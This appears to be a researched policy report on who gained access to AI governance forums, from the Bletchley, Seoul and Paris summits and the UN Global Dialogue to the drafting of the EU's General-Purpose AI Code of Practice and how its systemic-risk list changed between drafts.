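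Scientific American also pointed out that the summit's term "frontier AI" echoed the name of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This suggests industry influence, but some of the vocabulary may have come from nonprofits, since the British government had said that its definition built on those used by "various civil society and corporate actors". *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) attributed the wider turn towards catastrophic risk partly to American technology companies, but welcomed their involvement because rules would probably fail without it. None of these critics traced how a company or nonprofit had changed the agenda.

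### What did the summit discuss and promise?

The agenda was narrow, though less so than some critics implied. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight roundtables from the first day. Three were about misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, and four were about what developers, governments, the international community and scientists should do. The other dealt with the effects of frontier AI on society, including crime, elections and inequality. Schaake chaired it on the day she signed the second letter, and her summary described known frontier AI as an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

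On the second day, Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, warned government leaders and company executives that AI could further entrench the power a handful of private companies hold over the economy (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). Rights advocates thus had a seat and a speaking slot, so their presence was not purely symbolic. But only one of the eight sessions was mainly about harm to society, and it was still about frontier AI, so a simple program that wrongly accuses people of benefit fraud would not have fitted the agenda.

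Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which covered human rights and the UN's development goals as well as catastrophe. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration international agreement on AI safety is a good start* took this breadth as a hopeful sign that governments had found the existential-risk framing too restrictive, but noted that the main difficulty was how governments would interpret and rank these values. Neither camp got the binding rules it wanted. The roundtable on loss of control had considered a pause in some frontier development, but governments did not agree to one.

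### The events outside

Britain did consult people who could not attend. It held 24 events, most with ministers present, according to the UK government's account of its preparations, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Participants broadly accepted the frontier risks on the agenda and also raised deepfakes, discrimination, job losses and autonomous weapons. The government promised that its new AI Safety Institute would examine social harms such as bias as well as cyber and biological threats.

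These events let people comment but gave them little chance to change the agenda. The government had already announced the frontier-only scope before the first partner event on 11 October, and its account doesn't identify any part of the programme that changed in response to participants' comments.

The largest alternative to the summit was the AI Fringe, a separate series of public events held in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November. It brought together companies, academics and civil society. The Ada Lovelace Institute, Connected by Data, the AI company Faculty and others helped edit its final paper. Civil society contributors complained there that public voices were absent from AI policy, and asked for laws that would let regulators demand information about AI systems. A citizens' jury called the People's Panel on AI reviewed both the Fringe and the summit's outcomes, and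 recommended a system of governance with citizens "at the heart of decision making".

The People's Summit for AI Safety, which The Citizens held on 30 October, was smaller than the Fringe and more hostile to the official summit. The group's *People's AI Summit Shares New Research* (2023) presented the event as an "antidote" to the official one. The organisers criticised the leading role of big technology companies and the neglect of harms that were already happening. Neither the Fringe nor the People's Summit gave participants any part in negotiating the declaration.

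### Seoul: a wider agenda with fewer seats

The next summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, was much smaller. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists nine academic and civil society organisations.

| Listed organisations | Bletchley | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 27 (23%) | 20 (40%) |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 (6%) | 3 (6%) |
| Industry | 40 (33%) | 18 (36%) |
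| Academia and civil society | 46 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

The Seoul list includes the two hosts and the Bletchley list leaves out Britain, but this makes little difference to the comparison. Industry's share stayed about the same, while the share for academia and civil society fell by more than half. Four of the nine academic and civil society groups at Seoul were universities or research academies. The others were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public tests of AI systems. None of the four clear rights groups from Bletchley was on the Seoul list, and the Future of Life Institute was the only clear catastrophic-risk nonprofit that remained. *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, from the Institute for the Future of Work in London, also described civil society's representation as minimal.

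Korean groups gave a more specific account of exclusion. The day before the Seoul summit, six organisations, including the digital-rights network Jinbonet and a committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, issued a statement (Minbyun, *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They complained that the organisers had not properly disclosed who would take part or how the meeting would work, and that Korean organisations that criticised their government's AI policy had not been invited. They blamed the hosts and wanted a forum open to all countries instead of "an elite club of a few developed countries". If their account is right, political disagreement with the host explains their absence better than competition from other nonprofits.

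The discussion became somewhat broader at the Seoul summit. "Inclusion" was one of the official themes, and Britain announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", meaning AI's effects on society as a whole. Cantwell-Corn, who had helped organise the first Bletchley letter, told Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that the main improvement was the attention to known harms. In the same article, Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that the lack of unions and civil society at Bletchley had "not necessarily been remedied".

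Cantwell-Corn also described a less visible form of exclusion. Companies fund much academic research on AI and control the computing power it needs, so they influence what researchers come to see as important. Governments then hire those researchers as independent experts. Ima Bello, who represented the Future of Life Institute at the summit, largely agreed that independent funding was missing. She wanted governments to discuss every risk, whether speculative or already present. Bello and Davies both compared AI with medicines, which companies cannot sell until a regulator approves them.

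At the AI Seoul Summit, ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* notes that the declaration went further than Bletchley's by committing governments to "actively" include a wide range of people in discussions about AI. But it didn't set a number of places for them or a procedure for filling those places. Sixteen companies also made voluntary safety commitments, which Cantwell-Corn called a way to avoid effective regulation. Bello also saw an element of regulatory capture in them.

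### Paris as a test

The AI Action Summit in Paris, on 10 and 11 February 2025, is the best available test of the crowding-out charge because catastrophic risk was no longer the central topic. If the people who had promoted that topic were the main obstacle for rights groups, those groups should have gained seats, firmer commitments or both.

The framing had clearly changed. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The organisers gave little prominence to the International AI Safety Report, the work of about 100 scientists, and included no follow-up with the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. A draft of the final statement had already leaked, and *Leaked*, a story in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that it "barely mentions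 AI risks".

Catastrophic-risk nonprofits and their allies complained about the Paris summit much as rights groups had at Bletchley. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that the summits' work on existential risk had been "guillotined", according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris*. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it was too vague. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote on X that the summit had missed an opportunity to take major risks seriously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked for more urgency in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

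Britain and the United States refused to sign. Tegmark told Euronews that countries had rejected the statement because it was weak. That is doubtful for the United States, since Vice President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the AI future by "handwringing about safety".

#### Did rights groups gain seats?

Rights groups gained some places at the Paris summit. Access Now's *AI Action Summit* reports that its staff attended the main event with partners, particularly from the EU. EDRi sent two people, AlgorithmWatch's two executive directors attended, and Amnesty's Damini Satija planned to attend throughout. None of these organisations was on the Bletchley list. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of notes from an attendee, also names people from Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, and two international trade union federations.

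There was also more consultation beforehand. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* describes a process that reached more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts, including people from unions and nonprofits. The Future Society, which belongs to the catastrophic-risk camp, led the expert part. It also ran an official side event on civil society's role with Connected by Data, Wikimedia France and others, according to Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI Governance*. This work widened participation, but only in the consultation and a side event.

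Access to governments was much poorer. Konstantinos Komaitis wrote in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) that civil society organisations had found it extremely difficult to get a ticket. Governments did not deal directly with other participants on the first day, met behind closed doors on the second, and wrote the final communiqué alone. Amnesty International's *France AI Action Summit must center enforceable regulation to AI driven harms* (2025) called civil society's place in the main agenda "wholly inadequate" and criticised the organisers for failing to help activists who needed visas.

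The new seats were also unevenly spread. Access Now regretted that so few organisations from the global majority (Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West) were invited. The Paraguayan digital-rights group TEDIC found Latin America largely absent, although the African Union had a notable presence. TEDIC's *AI Action Summit* adds that large technology companies dominated even the few panels on ethics and social effects. Access Now also thought the organisers had prioritised company representatives.

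#### Did they gain firmer commitments?

The Paris summit's final statement used language closer to that of the rights groups. The text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website promises an open and inclusive approach that would make AI "human rights based" and ethical as well as safe. Knott counted 58 countries among its signatories. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from existential threats but called the summit a missed opportunity.

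Rights groups were hardly more satisfied than the Future of Life Institute. Access Now thought the statement was well intentioned but contained no concrete action. ARTICLE 19's *AI Summit* acknowledged the statement's references to human rights, but warned that governments were starting to treat safeguards as an obstacle to innovation. EDRi regretted that the summit had put business needs above the public interest.

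Access Now and AlgorithmWatch welcomed a few practical initiatives, including Current AI, a new fund for AI in the public interest. But Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, criticised a French-led coalition on sustainable AI because its founding document imposed no enforceable obligations. AlgorithmWatch thought the main message in Paris was that Europe needed bigger AI, more infrastructure and lighter regulation, which was far from the accountability that rights groups had asked for at Bletchley.

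Paris therefore counts against the strong version of the charge. When catastrophic risk received less attention, investment and company interests took most of the space. More people from rights groups attended, and the groups won better wording but no binding promise. But the host, the size of the event and American policy all changed along with the framing, so a summit that kept Bletchley's size while dropping its focus on frontier risk might have turned out differently. The modest gain in attendance may also owe more to France's decision to hold a bigger event than to anything that happened to catastrophic-risk nonprofits.

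India, which co-hosted the Paris summit, held the next one in New Delhi in 2026. The Paris result may not hold for New Delhi, and checking would require the same comparison of its guest list, agenda and declaration. By that summer, rights groups were also taking their demands to another forum.

### The first UN dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance so that governments and others could discuss cooperation on AI. Its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, was far larger than Bletchley, with about 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Before the meeting, the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, asked for written submissions and held consultations online and in person (Davies, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*).

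At the end of the month, five civil society coalitions published a joint assessment: MAP-AI, the Global South Alliance, the Global Digital Justice Forum, the Global Digital Rights Coalition and civil society groups from the Gender in Digital Coalition. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they praised the co-chairs for bringing in diverse participants. But they found that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented, that some sessions neglected human rights, and that governments had few opportunities to talk directly with non-government participants.

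Their requests for the second dialogue indicate where access had been difficult. They asked the UN to help people from the Global South obtain visas, which had also been a problem in Paris. They wanted organisers to confirm speakers explicitly and announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead. They also wanted a way to contribute for people who could not attend or did not get a chance to speak. These requests do not prove that each of these things went wrong, but the request for two weeks' notice was probably a response to late changes.

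The coalitions' demands on substance were extensive:

- **Existing law.** The co-chairs should state in their summary that international human-rights law already applies to the design, sale and use of AI.
- **Assessment before harm.** Governments should require environmental and human-rights assessments throughout an AI system's supply chain, and gender assessments before deployment.
- **Liability and remedy.** Countries should cooperate on tracing harms to particular design choices, and people should be able to challenge decisions that AI systems make about them.
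- **Prohibitions or moratoria.** Governments should act against unacceptable uses, such as biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring and AI that selects targets without meaningful human control.
- **Money for oversight.** The UN's human-rights office should have the funds to monitor AI and advise governments.

The proposed prohibitions also covered AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Rights-oriented coalitions had put a central concern of catastrophic-risk nonprofits on the same list as facial recognition. They still objected to treating safety as purely technical, and asked governments to add social audits and tests that reflect local conditions.

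Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 50 organisations and experts, coordinated by 5Rights Foundation and including Amnesty, sent governments ten demands before the meeting. One was that companies should have to show that products affecting children are safe before selling them, which resembles the pre-release approval that Bello and Davies had wanted for AI in general.

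The dialogue was more open than any of the summits, but it did not give civil society a share in decisions. The five coalitions were asking for recognition in a co-chairs' summary, which cannot bind a government. At a separate gathering in Geneva on 8 July, 70 of the 180 people present came from civil society and 19 from governments. Participants concluded that international meetings had let people exchange views but had not made clear how those views affected the results. They did not attribute this problem to catastrophic-risk nonprofits.

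### Plans for the Geneva summit in 2027

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, and its foreign ministry previewed the preparations at the gathering on 8 July. The most detailed proposal for participation comes from two groups outside government, PAIRS, a network for public participation in AI, and the Global Governance Centre at the Geneva Graduate Institute. They are developing a "Citizens' Track" and hope to support hundreds of community assemblies around the world. They also hope to create "docking points", formal openings for the assemblies' conclusions at the summit and the next UN dialogue.

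Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggested, as first steps, that the UN's scientific panel on AI study gaps in the evidence on public attitudes and that organisers display findings from existing public consultations at the venue. These steps would be cheap, but governments could ignore the findings. Docking points would be a stronger form of participation if the hosts had to respond to the input they received through them.

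Another group, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, wants to change what the summit means by safety. It plans to publish the first full edition of a Global South AI Safety Report in time for the meeting. Its members argue that research has concentrated on what frontier models can do and neglected the conditions in which people use them. For example, users can get around a model's safeguards much more easily in languages with little training data.

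The Swiss hosts would still have to make room for this work on the official programme. Participants at the July gathering also asked for clearer selection criteria and an explanation of how their input changes outcomes. If the hosts published both, an organisation that failed to get a place in 2027 could find out why, which it could not have done from Bletchley's list of names.

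## Who had access to the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice?

Unlike the summit hosts, the European Commission's AI Office published its admission criteria before anyone applied to help write the Code. It also promised a place to every applicant who met them, so catastrophic-risk nonprofits did not take places from rights groups. Access to the drafting itself was more limited, because participants competed for speaking time, only 13 people became chairs or vice-chairs, and the AI Office reserved some meetings for the companies that build the models.

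### From the call to the final text

The European AI Office accepted applications to take part from 30 July to 25 August 2024, when much of Brussels is on holiday. It required organisations to appear in the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of lobbyists. It encouraged organisations that did not represent a wider group to work through one that did, so a small local rights group might have had to rely on a network such as EDRi. The AI Office held a public consultation at the same time, and the chairs used its roughly 430 submissions to prepare the first draft.

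The full group of participants, called the plenary, first met online on 30 September. Three rounds of drafting followed. In each, the chairs released a draft, met the four working groups online, took written comments and held separate workshops with model providers.

| Text | Released | Written comments due | Time to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days |
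| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, over Christmas |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | No further round | None |

The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They also presented their work to national officials and members of the European Parliament.

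For the second draft, the Commission scheduled the working-group meetings for 13 to 17 January but asked for written comments by the 15th. The group on companies' internal governance was due to meet on the 16th, so its members had to send their comments before they could question the chairs. The Commission planned the providers' workshops for the following week, so companies could still make their case in person after the written deadline.

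The third draft came out about three weeks late. The final text missed its 2 May deadline after what Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* describes as an intense lobbying campaign by the digital giants. The chairs presented the main changes at an online plenary on 3 July, a week before publication. The next day, when no formal round of comments remained, participants objected in a joint letter published by the European Writers' Council (2025) that the chairs had deleted provisions on public transparency.

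### How many people took part?

The published figures seem to contradict one another, mainly because they count different things. The usual figure of about 1,000 began as a count of applications. In September 2024, the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024) reported expressions of interest from almost 1,000 organisations and individuals. The Commission later used roughly the same number for attendance at the first plenary, and then for all "stakeholders", including member-state officials and international observers.

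*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, gives a smaller figure of nearly 400 approved organisations. Many of the remaining participants were probably academics and independent experts, whom the AI Office admitted as individuals.

The percentages are harder to reconcile. In CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Laura Caroli put industry at roughly 20% of all participants. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* put industry at nearly half and civil society at only 11%, but did not give a source or explain what it was counting.

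Both figures could be right if Caroli counted all participants and the European Partnership for Democracy counted only organisations. Industry would then have had about 200 places on either measure (20% of 1,000 or half of 400), and the 11% would mean about 44 civil society organisations. If the partnership instead counted all 1,000 participants, industry would have had nearly 500 places, more than twice Caroli's figure. The first explanation is more likely, but it is a guess.

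These figures don't show how many participants came from each camp. The European AI Office collected comments on the first draft through its *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), which had a single box for "civil society organisation". A digital-rights network and a nonprofit worried about extinction would both have ticked it. Staff from either camp who joined as individuals, as CeSIA's head of policy did, could have ticked "other independent expert" instead.

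Participants had trouble finding out who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had asked for a full list of individuals but had not received one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards.

Only an upper limit can be estimated for each camp. If there were about 44 civil society organisations, each camp must have had fewer than that, because both took part. The number of individual experts sympathetic to either camp is unknown. There is therefore no public evidence that one camp outnumbered the other in the plenary.

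### The 13 chairs and vice-chairs

The chairs held the scarcest and most powerful positions in the drafting process. Only academics and other independent experts could apply. The AI Office selected chairs for their expertise, independence and ability to run a large drafting process, and also considered gender and geography. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three influential members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the international expertise of the people leading the groups.

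| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| Assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical measures against systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Companies' internal governance of systemic risk | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

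Nine of the 13 worked on systemic risk. Several had already worked on the safety of frontier AI, according to the biographies in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Zacherl and Rajkumar had helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute. Privitera, who founded the KIRA Center, an AI policy nonprofit in Berlin, was lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Anderljung had been deputy director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the catastrophic-risk organisations on the Bletchley guest list. Bengio had been on the British taskforce whose membership The Citizens criticised in 2023.

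The other four had more varied backgrounds. Ziosi was researching standards for frontier AI, but her doctoral work had been on algorithmic bias. Samwald studied the use of AI in science and medicine, including how to make it safe and reliable. Reuel was a doctoral student in technical AI governance. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, had signed the second Bletchley letter, which asked governments to pay more attention to present harms.

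The transparency and copyright group had a different mix of backgrounds. Peukert and Castets-Renard were law professors, Oliver studied "human-centric" AI, and Bommasani researched the effects of general-purpose models on society. There was some overlap, since Oliver sat on the advisory panel for the safety report that Privitera had led. Only one of the 13 biographies, Castets-Renard's, mentions research on human rights. The AI Office made her a vice-chair for copyright, so she had no formal role in the groups that would decide how to treat risks to fundamental rights.

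These appointments are better evidence for the seats claim than anything in the plenary. The number of posts was limited, people with a background in frontier safety held at least five of the nine on systemic risk, and none of the biographies lists a job at a digital-rights organisation. But without a list of unsuccessful candidates, it is unclear whether anyone from a rights group applied and was displaced.

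The selection criteria also offer a simpler explanation than lobbying by nonprofits. The AI Office wanted people who could combine "highly technical submissions" on subjects such as testing models and protecting them from attack. Many frontier-safety researchers could show that expertise more easily than a campaigner against facial recognition could. The AI Office could have treated knowledge of discrimination or human-rights law as equally necessary for assessing systemic risk, since the AI Act's definition of such risk includes harm to fundamental rights. Its narrower idea of expertise favored the frontier-safety camp, whether or not anyone in that camp had lobbied for it.

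### Separate meetings for model providers

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation in April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final text. The two watchdogs interviewed people involved in the process, some anonymously, and obtained confidential lobbying papers that Microsoft and Google had sent to EU governments. Among other things, the companies wanted to make checks for large-scale illegal discrimination optional.

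The main finding about access was that providers met the chairs in workshops without other participants. The reported list of invitees included fifteen US companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. These made up nearly half the list, which must have had a little over 30 companies in total.

The Commission had announced these meetings openly, reasoning that providers were the "main addressees" of the Code, the companies that would have to follow it. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) set the first meeting for 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, so companies could talk to the chairs before other participants had a text to comment on. The meeting took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. By late March 2025, the provider workshops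 had reached their fourth round, according to the timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The AI Office had promised to share minutes of these meetings with everyone in the plenary, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it had not. If they were right, a rights group could see that the chairs had weakened a measure but could not check what companies had told the chairs about it.

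#### What other participants could do

Working group participants could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular questions, but sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, which took part in the process, said there was no chat function and that people could react to speakers only with emojis.

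The Commission described the meetings more favourably. For the first draft, it planned to invite "a balanced set of stakeholders" to speak while everyone else asked questions and took part interactively, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Both accounts can be true, because the organisers could select a few participants to speak. But Corporate Europe Observatory also found that the deadline to request a speaking slot could fall before participants received the document they wanted to discuss.

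Only ten questions were likely to get an answer, so a well-organised group of nonprofits, experts or companies could in theory have used the voting to push its own questions to the top and crowd out others. None of the people quoted in the investigation described catastrophic-risk nonprofits doing this. Pfister Fetz's complaint suggests that any coordination was difficult, since participants did not know who their allies were.

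Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own. The chairs first announced plans for one in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Van der Geest said the organisers told participants at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible. Providers had met the chairs before there was a draft.

#### The consultants

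The AI Office also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting. According to insiders, the three organisations prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and CEPS's paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft.

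*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, thought the ties could be politically problematic but did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The investigation did not identify any comment that the consultants had left out or distorted.

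#### The Commission's denial

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the main finding. He said in Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had been able to contribute "through the same channels". The Commission's own notices contradict the second claim, since they show that it offered providers workshops "in addition to" their places in the plenary. The case that companies had better access therefore does not depend on anonymous interviews.

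The complaints about Slido, missing minutes and sidestepped questions depend on participants' accounts. Two interviewees, Pfister Fetz and van der Geest, spoke on the record. The European Writers' Council repeated its criticism in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). Neither organisation is neutral, but they represent different interests and described similar problems.

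### Google's opposite complaint

Google, by contrast, complained at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that "model developers [were] heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's lobby register, similarly objected that "members of civil society" were leading the working groups. That was a loose description of the chairs, most of whom were academics or researchers.

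Google was right about the numbers, since even if all of the roughly 30 companies invited to the workshops had also joined the plenary, they would have made up about 3% of its 1,000 participants. Caroli, who was not speaking for industry, also thought that civil society and independent experts "substantially outnumber" industry. She warned that a voluntary code would have no legitimacy if it were drafted "against" the companies expected to sign it.

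The chairs read the comments and wrote the next draft, and the plenary did not decide anything by majority vote, so an hour of discussion with the chairs could do more to influence the text than several hundred allies in an online meeting. Companies also had leverage that rights groups lacked, because they could refuse to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and thought the drafters wanted to concede just enough to get them.

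Civil society organisations also had fewer staff. Many relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. A source at a nonprofit focused on AI governance said that big technology companies had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. Equal deadlines favoured the companies, because a team of ten can read and answer a long technical draft in two weeks much more easily than one person can.

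Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was less critical. He said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all. That is a fair point about the law, but it does not explain why civil society had to wait until the third draft for its own workshop.

### Why Reporters Without Borders left and others stayed

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which defends press freedom, withdrew on 2 April 2025. According to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*, RSF said it left because the draft had no safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry had "overwhelming influence in the process". RSF was particularly worried about deepfakes and mass disinformation.

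RSF's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said that the third draft did not contain "a single concrete provision" against AI's proven dangers to reliable information. "We have not been heard," he added in De La Feld's *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (2025), and said in French that RSF would not play the useful idiot. In these statements, RSF blamed industry and did not mention catastrophic-risk nonprofits.

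RSF gave up little formal influence by leaving, because the last deadline for written comments had passed three days earlier. Leaving still allowed it to withhold the approval that staying would have implied. Organisations that stayed also worried about implying approval. One representative, who asked to remain anonymous, feared that continued participation would allow the Commission to "rubber stamp" the result, but also saw "a real risk that the bare minimums are lowered if we're not there". Each organisation had to judge whether leaving publicly would worry the Commission more than objecting privately.

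RSF's departure attracted some political attention. In the French Senate's *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), dated 14 May, the European affairs committee expressed concern about "widespread discontent" and about participants leaving. It asked the Commission to bring everyone back and not to settle for minimum requirements that would harm fundamental rights.

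The European Commission (2025) replied in August, after the Code was published. It said it had passed the opinion to the drafters before they finished, and defended the Code as a compromise shaped by more than a thousand stakeholders. The size of the plenary is a weak defence, because RSF's complaint was about how much influence participants had.

### Whom did the access rules favour?

Model providers had the most access to the drafters. The AI Office invited neither rights groups nor catastrophic-risk nonprofits to the provider workshops, so neither can have taken the other's place there. Late in the process, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) that only leading US companies had seen the latest text.

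Among everyone else, the rules favoured people with technical knowledge and time. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some civil society groups praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical demands a barrier. Participation was probably easier for specialists in frontier safety than for rights groups with broad mandates, especially as three of the four working groups dealt with systemic risk. Frontier safety specialists also did better when the AI Office appointed the chairs, though there is no public evidence that a nonprofit influenced its choices.

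In its paper *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human-rights organisation WITNESS criticised the Commission for a "closed-doors process conducted with industry" and asked it to work with civil society and academic organisations when it updates the Code.

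## Why did fundamental-rights risks become optional in drafts of the Code?

Rights groups' main complaint about the Code's content concerned its third draft, which the chairs released in March 2025. The draft required providers of the most capable models to assess four risks, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The chairs had moved discrimination from the required list to a second list of risks "for potential consideration", which also included risks to privacy and freedom of expression, and sexual images of children.

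This change is the most promising evidence for the framing version of the crowding-out charge, since the text lost a rights provision but kept most of its provisions on catastrophe. The change is easy to trace because the drafts are public, but its cause is harder to establish. The possible causes are pressure from catastrophic-risk nonprofits, lobbying by companies, and the drafters' own reading of the law.

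### The risk list in four versions

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic. The chairs cut the list to five in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and to four in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In the final safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) kept those four but changed what providers must do about other risks. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

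| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Other risks to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may identify" more, such as large-scale surveillance |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | A separate list of "additional risks", including privacy, surveillance and sexual images made without consent |
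| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | A list "for potential consideration", which now includes discrimination |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Signatories must consider rights risks, then fully assess any they identify as systemic |

Accounts differ on when the two tiers began. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) dates them to the first draft. The draft's text supports this, since it required signatories to assess six risks and let them add others. The lower tier didn't get its own list until the second draft, which may explain the confusion.

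Most rights risks were therefore never compulsory. No draft required every provider to assess its model's effect on privacy or surveillance. In the first draft, the chairs left open how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. In the second, they put both in the lower tier of additional risks. One passage committed signatories to "considering" these risks, but another only "invited" them to draw on the list.

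The losses in March were narrower than the word "optional" suggests, but still important. The chairs removed discrimination from the required list and cut the reference to election interference from the entry on manipulation. "Risk to democratic processes" appeared in the lower tier. Providers had previously been required to set "risk tiers" for every risk they identified. These are measurable levels of danger, at least one of which the provider must treat as unacceptable. From March, the chairs required them only for the four risks on the required list.

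The list of catastrophic risks had also shrunk. The first draft listed using AI to automate AI research as a separate risk, and the chairs merged it into "loss of human oversight" in the second.

### What a provider had to do about discrimination

Suppose a company is about to release a model that employers will probably use to rank job applicants.

Under the first draft, a company had to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk whatever it thought of the evidence. It had to work out how its model could cause such discrimination and how likely that was. It also had to sort the model's dangerous features into tiers of severity, including one for features that would be intolerable without safeguards.

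The second draft was more specific. It mentioned the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and illegal patterns that might pass from one model into many products. It excluded intentional misuse and lawful expression. The company had to define an unacceptable level of discrimination, perhaps as a difference in how often the model recommended equally qualified men and women. It then had to test the model with state-of-the-art methods and report the risk to the AI Office, with and without safeguards.

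The third draft required a company to assess a systemic risk of discrimination from its model only if two conditions were met. The company had to be able to reasonably foresee the risk, and the risk had to be specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The duty was therefore conditional rather than strictly optional. But the company itself decided whether the conditions were met, and it could easily conclude that the risk was not specific to advanced models, because much weaker ones also discriminate.

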